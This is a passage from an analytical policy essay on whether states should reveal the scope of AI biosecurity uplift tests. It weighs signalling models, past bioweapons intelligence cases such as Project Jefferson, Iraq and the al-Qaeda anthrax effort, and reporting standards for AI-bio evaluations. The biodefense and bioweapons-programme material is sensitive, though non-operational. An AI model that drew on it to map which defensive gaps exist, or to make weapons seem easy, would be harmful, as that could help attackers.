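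Suppose the rhinos are in the lowlands on 52% of days, and the ranger guards one of the two at random. If the ranger says nothing, the poacher expects to gain 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02 by trying a lowland pasture, so she goes, and the ranger loses 2.6 a day on average. Now suppose the ranger reveals where the rhinos are on one lowland day in thirteen. On all other days, the rhinos are equally likely to be in the lowlands or the mountains, so the poacher expects to gain nothing by going and loses nothing by staying at home. If she stays at home on those days, she attacks only on the 4% of days when the ranger reveals the location, and the ranger's average loss falls to 0.2 a day.

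This works because the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. The poacher dislikes a wasted trip, but the ranger gains nothing from it. Rabinovich and colleagues show that when one side's gain always equals the other's loss, the defender can't do better than reveal nothing, because the attacker can always ignore what it hears. The example with categories A and B meets that condition, which partly explains why secrecy does so well in it. A rival state with a lot to lose from retaliation is more like the poacher, and some disclosure might deter it.

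Similar arguments come from computer security. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2009), in *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers*, find that well-protected targets can deter attackers by signalling their level of protection, since attackers who want money tend to prefer easier victims. In a model by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), the defender signals its ability to retaliate but can't always tell who attacked. In some equilibria the signal deters attacks, but in another the defender benefits from inducing more of them.

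Given these findings, a government could sensibly publicise a finished defence, such as a full stockpile, and keep an uplift test quiet. A stockpile lowers an attacker's chance of success, while an attacker who learns that the government has tested AI models on Agent A might just as easily conclude that it hasn't solved the problem.

### How well do the models fit uplift tests?

An uplift test prevents harm only if somebody acts on the result, perhaps by adding safeguards to the model or buying a drug. If a test led to no action, the losses in the two-category example would stay at 10 and 4. The state would then lose 10 by openly testing the weak category, and 7 by either always testing the same category or secretly testing the weak one, so secrecy would be no better than a fixed rule. Pooling should also be easier with tests than with Powell's defences, since a state that can't afford to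 protect both categories may well be able to afford a second set of questions.

Powell's model has only one attacker, who both watches the defence and has to overcome it. Uplift tests mainly guard against people who need a chatbot's help, but the observer most likely to obtain a secret list of what the tests cover is a foreign intelligence service. A rival state with its own laboratories would lose little if a developer made its model refuse dangerous questions. Officials therefore can't assume that protection against amateurs will make up for leaking the list to a much more capable adversary. If the state published the list, amateurs could read it too.

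Signals also tend to be clearer in the models than in practice. In the first version of the example, open spending on the weak category identifies it with certainty. A test's scope is usually much weaker evidence. Suppose convenience and habit also affect the state's choice, so that it spends on the weak category only 60% of the time and on the strong one otherwise. If the attacker sees the spending, it does best to strike the undefended category, and the state loses 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 on average. Hiding the spending reduces the average loss to 6.3, a gain of only 0.1, compared with 2.5 when the spending always reveals the weakness.

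A rival may also have no intention of attacking. It might want to know what another state fears so that it can prepare its own hospitals, or because its spies collect everything. Suppose that in the first version of the example, the rival gains from an attack whatever the state loses, but would lose 8 to retaliation. If the state spends openly on the weak category, the rival would gain 9, so it attacks. It would gain only 7 under a fixed rule and 6.5 under secret spending, so in those cases it doesn't attack. Secrecy then saves the state the whole 9. If the rival would lose 10 to retaliation, it never attacks and secrecy saves nothing. Hiding a weakness is therefore most valuable against a rival that is close to undecided, and few governments are likely to be undecided about a biological attack on a nuclear power.

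Some of the harm that biodefense prevents comes from natural outbreaks, which don't depend on what a state reveals about its spending. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, a companion to his paper on private information, includes threats with both a strategic and a natural part, such as bioterrorism and ordinary outbreaks. If a vaccine would also be useful in a natural epidemic, a state has more reason to buy it openly, because that benefit remains even if a rival learns from the purchase.

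Biological harm can also spread back to the attacker. Bier gives this as one reason not to spend a whole security budget on smallpox, since attackers may fear a "blowback" of epidemics in their own communities. In the first version of the example, without retaliation, suppose a disease in the weak category would spread back and cause the rival a loss of 6. The rival would then net 3 from striking the weak category and 4 from striking the strong one. If the spending were open, the rival would strike the strong category and the state would lose 4. If it were secret, the rival couldn't tell the categories apart and the state would lose 6.5 on average, so hiding the weakness would make the state worse off.

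That result requires a rival that can't judge for itself which disease would spread, and a rival state with competent biologists usually can. The rival may also have protected its own population. More generally, a rival's preferred target needn't be the state's weakest category, so a list of the state's weaknesses would be an unreliable guide to how the rival would use it.

Openness does further harm if officials start choosing tests for their effect on observers. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, finds a similar problem in business. A firm that moves first can benefit from announcing how much it will produce, but the announcement also shows its competitor how strong the firm expects demand to be. The firm therefore has a reason to cut production to make the market look poor, and it may end up earning less than the competitor. A government that published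 the scope of every test might likewise drop the one it most needed because the topic looked revealing. Running that test in private would let it learn about the danger while concealing its interest.

But secrecy can slow repairs. A company can't develop a drug for a need it doesn't know about, and firms that screen DNA orders can't look for sequences the government won't share with them. In the two-category example, if the attacker strikes once a year and a state working openly needs one year to reduce the loss in the weak category from 9 to 5, its losses over four years are 9 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 24. A state working secretly loses an average of 6.5 a year until the repair is finished and 4.5 a year afterwards. Its four-year total is 22 if the repair takes two years, 24 if it takes three and 26 if it takes four, so secrecy is better only if the secret repair takes less than three years.

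Secrecy delays some repairs more than others, depending on who has to carry them out. One department could quietly fix the water-supply threat that Okutani describes. But a new vaccine needs manufacturers, trial volunteers, regulators and eventually hospitals, and the state would struggle to involve them all without revealing what the vaccine was for.

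## What have rivals concluded from biodefense programmes in the past?

Secret work on a weakness can also become public. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American intelligence agencies and the Defense Department had been studying biological threats in three secret projects. A rival could have learned something about American defences from the purpose of one of them, Project Jefferson, without seeing its results. But as far as the public record shows, the revelations mostly made other governments wonder whether the United States was complying with the treaty that bans biological weapons.

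### The three projects of 2001

Tucker outlines the projects in *Biological Threat Assessment*, an October 2004 article. In Project Clear Vision, a CIA contractor rebuilt and tested a small bomb of Soviet design. In Project Bacchus, a Defense Department agency built a mock weapons plant with equipment anyone could buy. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, to test whether the licensed American vaccine worked against it.

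Officials would have had little reason to plan Jefferson if they had been sure of their vaccine, so anyone who read the newspaper knew that in 2001 the American government had a doubt about it. Enemark writes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that Bacchus examined whether a would-be terrorist could assemble such a plant without any government noticing, so officials evidently weren't confident that they would notice. Clear Vision revealed less about American defences, since it mainly showed that officials still took Soviet designs seriously.

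Russia probably learned little from the news about Jefferson. Its scientists had published their work on the strain in 1997, so the Russian government already knew what they had made. Tucker also mentions that Moscow refused to share a modified anthrax strain, apparently the same one, which implies that Washington had asked for it. Asking for the strain reveals nearly as much doubt about the vaccine as planning to copy it. The article would have been more useful to governments that knew nothing of this exchange, but even they learned only that Washington doubted the vaccine, not whether it worked.

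Official American reports revealed more about protection against anthrax than Jefferson did. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) cites a Pentagon report to Congress showing that only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members, about 3.5%, had completed the course of vaccination by January 2003. A rival planning an attack in those years would have cared more about how few troops had the vaccine than about how well it worked against one unusual strain.

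Tucker reports that the affair troubled "many countries" because the United States had not declared the projects. He doesn't name the countries or mention any government that drew a conclusion about the vaccine. Some may have done so privately, since an intelligence service that spotted a weakness would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Enemark cautions that one team of reporters appears to be the only public source on the three named projects. It is also a little unclear whether Jefferson went ahead, since Tucker calls it a plan and Enemark writes as though the work took place.

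The public argument was about whether the three American projects were legal. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the legality of holding microbes and toxins depends on their purpose, so a state may keep small amounts of a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine. A separate paragraph bans weapons and means of delivery designed for hostile use, with no exception for defensive work. Enemark therefore considers Clear Vision the most likely of the three to have broken the treaty, the legality of Bacchus doubtful at best, and Jefferson the closest to being lawful. James Leonard, who led the original American negotiations, also held that the treaty was never meant to allow delivery devices for defensive purposes. The Bush administration replied that all three projects were lawful because their intent was defensive. American domestic law exempts delivery systems meant for peaceful purposes,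 which may be why officials thought Clear Vision was legitimate.

Clear Vision thus drew the most serious accusation even though it revealed the least about weaknesses. Critics were looking for evidence of a breach, and a bomb is better evidence of that than a vaccine trial. An intelligence analyst looking for weak defences would have been more interested in the project that revealed the most about a weakness, which was also the easiest to defend in law.

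### The declarations and the inspection protocol

The Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, but it has no inspectors. To partly make up for this, its members agreed at conferences in 1986 and 1991 to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures. Each member is supposed to describe its biodefense research, among other things. Nobody verifies the declarations, so their value depends on whether other members believe them.

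The United States had long presented its declarations as a model, but they omitted the secret projects. According to Tucker, the Bush administration seemed to imply, in justifying the omission, that the declarations covered only the Defense Department's activities. That might explain the omission of Clear Vision, a CIA project, but not of Bacchus, which a Defense Department agency ran in 1999 and 2000. Jefferson began only in early 2001, so it may have been too recent to declare.

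An omission looks worse when it comes from a government with a reputation for openness. Suppose a rival starts with a 10% suspicion that a state has an offensive programme, and thinks 95% of states with one would leave secret projects out of their declarations. Discovering an omission raises its suspicion to 26% if it believes 30% of purely defensive states would do the same, but hardly changes it if it believes 90% would. Washington had encouraged others to expect complete declarations by holding up its own as the standard.

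A rival might also be wrong to treat an omission as a decision by the whole government. Tucker writes that the National Security Council's staff, who coordinate policy between departments, didn't fully know about some secret biodefense work under President Clinton. Before the late 1990s the programme had been fairly open, with detailed annual reports to Congress, but Congress wasn't told when the policy changed. An official who prepared a declaration could therefore have left out a project in good faith. Similarly, the people who publish a summary of an uplift test's scope may not know what another agency is testing.

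Diplomats had spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and added inspections. The Bush administration rejected the draft in the summer of 2001, weeks before the newspaper article. Tucker writes that one reason was concern that inspectors might compromise classified threat research. Officials also doubted that the protocol would catch cheats and worried about companies' trade secrets.

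Once the projects became public, the rejection looked different, because a state might refuse inspections either to hide its weaknesses from terrorists or to hide a breach of the treaty. The refusal was poor evidence for either explanation, and it prevented the inspections that might have helped foreign governments choose between them. In November 2002, when the treaty's members resumed a suspended conference, a group of non-governmental organisations gave delegations a draft code of conduct for biodefense that would have prohibited building delivery devices designed for hostile use, even for defensive research.

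### Tucker's argument and the replies

Tucker argues that secret threat research creates a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, and they respond in ways that leave everyone worse off. Offensive and defensive work on biological agents differ mainly in intent, and because governments find intent hard to judge, they react to what a rival is able to do. Secrecy is officially meant to stop terrorists from learning about American vulnerabilities, but it also hides evidence that might show the work is defensive. Rivals may then start similar research, and a programme that begins as defence may drift towards offence.

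Tucker writes that if Iran had carried out the same three projects in secret, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of violating the treaty. Enemark describes a comparable real case, in which a 2005 State Department report judged that China maintained parts of an offensive programme and cited research that Chinese military scientists had been publishing openly since 1993. The department warned that their techniques could be useful for weapons. A year earlier, the deputy director of NBACC, the American government's own threat laboratory, had presented a research plan that included similar topics.

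In this documented case, American officials inferred China's intent from the subjects of its research. They did not publicly suggest that China was studying these subjects because it feared for its own defences, although that would have been a reasonable hypothesis. They may have had secret intelligence that pointed towards weapons, so the published papers may not have been decisive. Still, the Chinese scientists had published their results, and their government was accused anyway. Tucker's remedy of greater openness would have to overcome the same tendency to infer hostile intent from research subjects.

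Tucker also thought that threat researchers overestimated terrorists' skills and that, when they tried to imagine an enemy's weapon, they tended to imagine the one they would build themselves. He feared, too, that an insider might steal dangerous material. When he wrote, the FBI had not solved the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which killed five Americans, but he suspected someone with experience in biodefense. Bergen (CTC Sentinel, 2026) recounts that the FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher, solely responsible. This supports Tucker's worry about insiders, though Ivins worked in ordinary vaccine research and needed no secret threat project.

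Defenders of the research point to the poor quality of the alternatives. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, argue that threat assessments are often unclear or late, while advances in biology and the possibility of crude attacks by non-state groups keep widening the range of threats. They want laboratory data to help governments with limited money tell real hazards from imagined ones. The Bush administration added that early research would shorten the wait between discovering a new threat and having a drug or vaccine against it. Koblentz estimates that wait at eight to ten years for a new vaccine.

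Petro and Carus have a good answer to Tucker's complaint about guesswork, because an experiment can show that a feared weapon would not work. The results are less reassuring to foreign governments, which may see only that the experiment took place. Okutani attributes part of the controversy to the public knowing little about how officials decide what research they need. Explaining that process more fully might reassure other states, but it would also help them draw conclusions about American defences from each study.

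A promise of restraint can have the same side effect. Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed threat analysis at the Department of Homeland Security, said in 2004 that its scientists would not make organisms more dangerous just to see what happened. They might study such an organism if they had validated information that somebody else had made one and if they believed it exposed a possible vulnerability. This rule is reassuring about intent, but it also makes such studies unusual and therefore more revealing. A rival that believes the promise and learns of such a study can conclude that American officials have intelligence about the organism and doubts about a countermeasure.

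Tucker's proposals face this difficulty too. He wanted the president to renounce research that creates more dangerous organisms, but to allow rare tests of standard drugs and vaccines against strains that other countries had already made. He also wanted the yearly declarations to list every project, including secret ones, with the sensitive technical details removed. An entry for Jefferson could have met that standard with one line about testing a licensed vaccine against a modified strain. Terrorists could not have learned any biology from that line, but it would still have revealed the doubt about the vaccine to every member of the Convention.

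Tucker might fairly answer that this drawback is worth accepting. The doubt was about one strain, and officials could resolve it with an experiment, whereas a reputation for secret weapons work can last for decades. His argument is weaker if a test reveals a serious gap that will take ten years to close.

### How often suspicion has been wrong

Rivals have a poor record of judging one another's biological programmes. During the Second World War, Koblentz writes, the Allies greatly exaggerated the German threat. Hitler had forbidden the development of biological weapons, and Germany did very little offensive research. The Allies began crash programmes to develop both weapons and defences. The American military also badly underestimated Japan's programme, and learned its real extent only from interviews with Japanese personnel during and after the war.

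Western governments later underestimated the Soviet programme. A 1970 American review described useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiles as "nonexistent". In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain. After hearing from him, British and American intelligence doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities.

American intelligence first underestimated Iraq's bioweapons programme, then overestimated it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it missed several key sites, including the main production plant. Before the 2003 invasion, it believed that Iraq had an active programme larger than the one before the Gulf War. When American forces found two trailers that resembled the mobile weapons plants they expected, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called them the strongest evidence so far of such a programme. British experts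 and some American ones disagreed, and the leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. According to Bergen, the war killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

Governments or others have suspected 44 countries of pursuing biological weapons since 1915, according to Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Of these countries, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Roughly four in ten suspicions therefore appear to have been baseless. The figures don't show how many programmes nobody suspected, or how often a suspicion began with defensive research.

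Koblentz blames secrecy and the overlap between civilian and military biology for many of these errors. Without reliable intelligence, governments may plan for the worst case, and as more countries expand their biodefense programmes, other governments may see those programmes as threats. He notes that the biggest intelligence breakthroughs have come from defectors, because only an insider can explain what a programme is for. An analyst who has only a list of research topics or a leaked test scope lacks that explanation.

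These cases are better evidence of how states judge a rival's weapons than of how they judge its defences. Intelligence agencies had orders to look for weapons programmes, and historians wrote about what the agencies had looked for. If a state correctly identified a gap in a rival's vaccines but did nothing with the knowledge, that would not appear in these histories. Some of the agents that Iraq and the Soviet Union chose surprised American experts, which suggests that attackers don't simply choose from a defender's list.

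### Russia's allegations about laboratories in Ukraine

Ukraine's case shows that a government can make public use of a biodefense programme without revealing what it believes about the programme. Under a 2005 agreement, the Pentagon paid for equipment and training at Ukrainian public-health and veterinary laboratories. The money came from a programme the United States set up after the Cold War to secure dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. By June 2022, according to the Pentagon, it had supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites over two decades.

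In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry claimed that these laboratories had been developing components of biological weapons. Russia took the claim to the UN Security Council, where Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, said the UN was not aware of any such programme. In June, Russia invoked Article V of the Convention, under which members agree to consult one another about problems.

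The members met in Geneva in September for a formal consultative meeting, only the second in the treaty's history. (At the first, in 1997, Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft.) One of Russia's questions was in effect about test scope. Russia asked why the laboratories had studied pathogens that it said did not match Ukraine's current health problems. The United States and Ukraine answered that the work was peaceful and meant to detect and prevent outbreaks. The meeting ended without agreement on whether the answers were adequate.

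Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of investigation. On 2 November, only China voted with Russia in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia had failed to persuade most of the council that its evidence deserved an inquiry, though the abstentions weren't a finding for either side.

The programme concentrated on dangerous pathogens, including some that cause few illnesses in a normal year, because it was created to secure Soviet collections and watch for dangerous outbreaks. A weapons designer would also be interested in these pathogens, so the choice of pathogens alone could not show what the programme was for, but Russia treated it as evidence of intent to develop weapons.

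It is hard to know whether any Russian analyst believed the accusation, because Russia was at war with Ukraine and had an obvious use for the claim whether or not it was true. Unless better evidence appears, the episode is best treated as propaganda. It does show the limits of openness, since the United States had acknowledged its support for the laboratories for years and Russia built its case partly on that acknowledged work. A government that publishes the scope of an uplift test should expect a hostile government to quote the list of agents as proof of a weapons programme, whatever the list reveals.

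### The al-Qaeda message

The most direct statement by an adversary about what it learned from its enemy appears in a message between leaders of a terrorist group, al-Qaeda. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief, on 15 April 1999. The message was on two computers that Alan Cullison, a reporter for The Wall Street Journal, bought in Kabul in late 2001. The seller claimed that they came from Atif's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reprints part of the text Cullison published.

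Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, dangerous as such weapons were, al-Qaeda's leaders had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". American warnings, as he described them, kept returning to the worry that people could make these weapons easily from ordinary materials. He also noted that defence against them was very difficult.

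Al-Zawahiri's message is better evidence of a real inference than anything Russia said about Ukraine, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no foreign audience to impress. But he drew his conclusions from public warnings and a published book, not from a biodefense programme. He concluded in general terms that these weapons were powerful, apparently easy to make and hard to stop, and he mentioned no particular American vaccine or detector that might fail.

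The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that al-Zawahiri may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up later in Afghanistan. The link is plausible, but al-Zawahiri named nobody in the passage, and many other officials and journalists were giving similar warnings.

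Other sources also differ from his account of how al-Qaeda became interested. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) treats al-Qaeda's work as the result of a long-standing ambition, which bin Laden called a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* discusses a manuscript by a man who claimed to have sat on the group's ruling council. According to the manuscript, leaders early on hoped that such weapons would deter the United States, and thought nuclear ones would do it best. The Belfer Center likewise concludes that anthrax was probably a substitute for a nuclear bomb that the group doubted it could get.

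These explanations are partly compatible. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, so the group was thinking about such weapons before Cohen's broadcast and apparently before the Tokyo attack. Al-Zawahiri's remark therefore can't explain the group's whole interest in these weapons, but it may well explain its interest in biological ones. Leaders who already wanted a powerful weapon and were struggling to get a nuclear one could have turned to biological weapons because American officials kept describing them as the easy alternative.

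The work proved harder than the warnings had implied. Al-Qaeda began its programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The scientist it recruited could not obtain what he needed and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor was still at work when the American-led invasion in October 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks had also failed, though it had far more money and scientific talent. Bergen finds that since 2001 terrorists have produced only crude chemical weapons of low lethality, and that people who tried to make the poison ricin almost always failed.

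An enemy can draw the wrong conclusion from a public warning and act on it. The American officials who spoke about biological weapons in the 1990s wanted money and support for better defences, and they had to stress the country's vulnerability to get them. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that a state with weak defences may encourage attackers if it relies mainly on those defences to deter them. She would put more emphasis on how much these weapons cost and how little they achieve.

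A headline claiming that chatbots can help beginners make Agent A is an uplift test's nearest equivalent to Cohen's bag of sugar. A small group could reach the same conclusion as al-Zawahiri did in 1999, that the weapon is easy to make, even if the test found only a slight improvement on one harmless proxy task. A foreign intelligence service would be more likely to read past the headline to see what the test covered, but the al-Qaeda message is not evidence of how well the service would interpret that information.

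## How can a state share its test design without showing its priorities?

A government can share its testing methods at lower risk by limiting what it discloses about a test, or by designing the test so that even its full scope reveals little. The published rules on reporting biological tests cover only disclosure, and they were written mainly with terrorists and criminals in mind, not foreign intelligence services.

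### Two sets of reporting rules

The developers' association published the best-known rules in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the details of a test by who may see them:

| Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general field of biology, type of test, participants' expertise, main findings, limitations |
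| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results |
| Those responsible for safeguards, such as the model's developer | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private question sets |

Testers may still keep the sub-domain (virology, for instance) private and describe the participants only in general terms. If a threat is very severe, the Forum would keep the full threat model mostly private, even within trusted networks.

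The Forum restricts details that might help someone misuse a model or draw attention to a way of doing so. Under that standard, a short description of a test's scope can usually be shared. The table has no obvious place for a rival government, which is not a trusted contact and has no part in fixing the model, so it should see only what the public sees. But a government that enters talks about testing presumably intends to tell its counterpart more than it tells the public.

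The exceptions can also hint at the results if testers invoke them after seeing those results. Suppose one test in five gives an alarming result, and testers withhold the sub-domain after 80% of alarming results but only 10% of reassuring ones. Out of 100 tests, they would withhold it for 16 alarming results and 8 reassuring ones. A reader who found it missing could therefore put the chance of an alarming result at two in three. A government can avoid this by deciding what to publish before it runs the test, though it will sometimes have to publish a detail it would rather withhold.

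The STREAM reporting standard is based on what outsiders need to judge a test. McCaslin and colleagues call for a description of the threat, which might state whether the developer is concerned about viruses or bacteria, and about known or novel pathogens. The Forum lets testers withhold similar detail. For full marks under STREAM, a developer must also explain why the test is a suitable measure of the danger.

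A government could still follow most of STREAM without discussing threats, because only three of its 28 criteria concern them. Most of the others cover measurement, such as who graded the answers, how much the graders agreed, which safeguards were switched on and how uncertain the scores are. A rival that read these details would learn whether the testers were competent but little about what worried them.

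One of the three threat criteria calls for a sample question, which testers may redact, but they need to do so carefully. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the question hides the pathogen's name completely, but the label covering the name in the sample answer reveals that the pathogen is a virus.

Developers lose no marks for omitting sensitive details if they show them to an independent party and that party confirms in the report that it has seen them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an AI safety institute for the role. That works for a company, but a national institute reporting on its own tests would need another party to review the details it omits.

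### Ten categories and unequal effort

Changing the test can hide a state's priorities even if its full scope leaks. Suppose a state divides biological threats into ten categories, A to J, and has a serious gap in its defenses against one of them. A rival knows the gap exists but not which category it is in, so it starts by giving each category a 10% chance.

If the state would test all ten categories whatever its fears, it is pooling, and the rival's estimate for every category stays at 10%.

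Now suppose the state has 1,000 questions and writes 280 on C and 80 on each of the others. The rival believes that such a state gives the extra questions to its gap half the time. The other half of the time, it gives them to a category it picked for some unrelated reason, such as having the right experts on the staff, and all ten are equally likely. C would then get the extra questions with probability 0.55 if it were the gap and 0.05 if it were not. The rival's new estimate for C is

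0.1 × 0.55 / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.55.

The estimate for C has risen from 10% to 55%, and the estimate for each of the others has fallen to 5%, even though the state tested all ten.

To prevent this, the state would have to write 100 questions on each category, which would make its results on C less precise. If a model gets about half the questions right, the margin of error on its score for C is roughly 6 percentage points with 280 questions and 10 with 100. A margin of 6 points in every category would require 2,800 questions, nearly three times as many as the state has.

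Giving each category the same number of questions may not hide a state's priorities. If category C is the only one with a human trial, or if its questions are replaced every six months while the others are two years old, a rival can still infer that C is a priority.

A state could instead share a balanced test and run a second, private one on whatever worries it most. This costs more than a single test, and a partner may suspect that the shared test is only for show. If the private test leaked, it would also reveal more than an ordinary one, because it would cover only the state's main worries.

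### Lists, padding and lotteries

A state that cannot test everything can use a list drawn up by someone else to set the scope of its tests. The Australia Group, an informal body of more than 40 governments that coordinate their export controls, publishes one for biological agents. If a state tests what is on the list, a rival learns only that the state uses the list. The list is free, and a partner can check the scope of the tests against it in minutes, but would still have to read the questions to judge their quality.

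Using the export lists can make a test less valid, because governments drew them up to control trade in dangerous materials, and the agents on them need not be the ones with which a chatbot would help most. The lists may also omit newer threats. A state that adds an item to fill a gap draws attention to that item. China does not belong to the Australia Group, so it might object to using the group's list as the basis for anything shared.

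Padding means adding test topics that the state cares little about. Suppose the state has three priorities among the ten categories and tests those three plus three others. A rival that knows about the padding can be only 50% confident that any given tested category is a priority, rather than certain. But it still knows that the four untested categories are not priorities.

The filler needs as much work as the real topics, or the rival will spot it, so padding doubles the work in this example. A partner that wanted proof of seriousness could ask the state to say in advance which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, and what it would do in response. Officials might struggle to write a sensible answer for a topic they had picked as filler. If the partner then worked out that half the test was padding, it would have good reason to doubt the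 rest.

A state can hide its priorities without deception by choosing test categories at random. If it draws four of the ten categories by lottery each year, each has a 40% chance of selection, whatever the state fears, and the test costs less than half as much as covering all ten.

The partner can take part in the draw. Each side secretly writes down a number from 0 to 9, both reveal their numbers at the same time, and the last digit of the sum determines the category. For example, 7 and 6 add up to 13, so category 3 is in the test. They repeat this until they have four different categories. Neither side can steer the result alone, so the partner knows that the state did not choose only easy topics.

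The lottery leaves the state's main worry untested in six years out of ten, and has a 22% chance of missing it three years running. Few ministers would accept that for a threat they took seriously, so a state that uses a lottery probably also needs a private test.

Drawing questions at random protects the state much less than drawing categories does. If the state drew 100 questions from its lopsided pool of 1,000, about 28 would concern C and about 8 would concern each of the others, so the rival could see the pool's imbalance. McCaslin and colleagues ask testers who use only part of a test to say how they chose the questions. "At random" is a good answer to a reader who suspects cherry-picking, but a random draw doesn't hide how the state built the pool.

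### Proxy tasks and broad categories

A proxy task conceals the agent of concern because several agents may require the same skill. Suppose five of the ten categories need one laboratory technique, and the state tests that technique with a harmless organism. A rival that was sure the state chose the task because of its biodefense gap could still only narrow the gap to those five categories, at 20% each. The work is also cheaper than research on dangerous agents because it does not need a high-security laboratory. Because the task is harmless, the state can share all of it, and a partner can repeat the test and check the scoring.

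The partner will also want to know why the testers think the harmless task is a good substitute for the dangerous one, and a full answer would require explaining the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum would share detailed interpretation of proxy tests only within trusted networks. A state that followed its rules would publish the task but withhold much of the reasoning, so the partner could confirm that the testers had run the test well but not that the task was a good substitute.

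Public research might fill some of that gap. In August 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI described a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the group will examine, among other things, whether the proxy tasks in published tests measure what they are meant to. If it found that a particular proxy worked well, a state could adopt it and cite that finding instead of its own threat assessment.

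A state can also run any test it likes and report only broad results, by stage of attack or level of risk. This takes almost no extra work, because only the summary changes. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* shows how this might look, although its prompts measure refusals, not uplift. It describes 542 prompts in three groups. Models should refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts no matter who asks, answer 149 on sensitive research only for verified researchers, and always answer the remaining 144. A government could publish one score for each group without naming any class of agent.

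Broad scores also hide detail from the partner. A model that scores 60% on one stage of an attack might score 60% on every topic within it, or 90% on half of them and 30% on the rest. SecureBio used its more detailed categories to find the topics on which models' safeguards were weak, which three summary scores would not have shown.

SecureBio gives its full test set only to developers and verified researchers who ask for it. A government could similarly let a few vetted foreign experts see the detail behind its summary, if it trusted them not to pass it on to their own governments. If the test itself leaks, reporting only in broad terms no longer protects the state, but a balanced test or a lottery still does.

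### One test for everyone

If several states agreed on one test and all ran it, its scope would no longer show what any one of them feared. They could also split the cost, but agreeing on the scope would be difficult.

Diplomats have faced a similar problem with the Biological Weapons Convention. Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* that a single threat model that all the treaty's members accepted would be ideal for designing transparency measures but very hard to produce. Many governments keep their own models classified. Some experts also fear that a shared model could serve as a playbook for a weapons programme or show a secret programme what to avoid.

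Negotiating a common test could itself reveal priorities, because each side would see what the other proposed and what it refused to give up. Nominating categories in secret would help only if many states took part. Suppose two states each send a list of categories to a neutral body, which combines them. If the first state nominated A, B and C and the combined list is A, B, C and F, it knows the other state nominated F. With 20 states, it could not tell which of the others had nominated F. A common test therefore conceals least in a two-sided exchange such as the one between the United States and China.

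The two governments could avoid nominations by letting outsiders draft the test from published threat models. NTI's working group comes closest to this, though it will not test individual models. It plans to produce a shared classification of tests and a reporting template, and NTI says it will also clarify how test designs relate to the threat models behind them. Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public and may not exchange unpublished questions or data. The group may outline studies for its members' organisations to carry out on their own.

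The group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule hides a speaker's identity from the public, but not from the foreign evaluators in the room. In one planned exercise, participants will be given the same hypothetical or published finding and say what they would do about safeguards or release. The aim is to learn whether they disagree about the evidence, the threat model or the level of risk that calls for action. Even without any secret data, a careful listener might learn how cautious another country's testers are.

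A common test also has to be stored somewhere. If every government holds a copy, dangerous questions and answers reach a rival's weapons scientists, and the questions are more likely to end up in a model's training data. Harmless proxy tasks would avoid the danger but make the test less valid, as already described.

A shared test is the easiest kind to check. Both states could run it on the same openly available model and compare their scores. They would have to agree on the settings first because, as NTI notes, a model may score differently if testers set its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max". If the settings matched and the scores were still far apart, one state would have to explain the difference.

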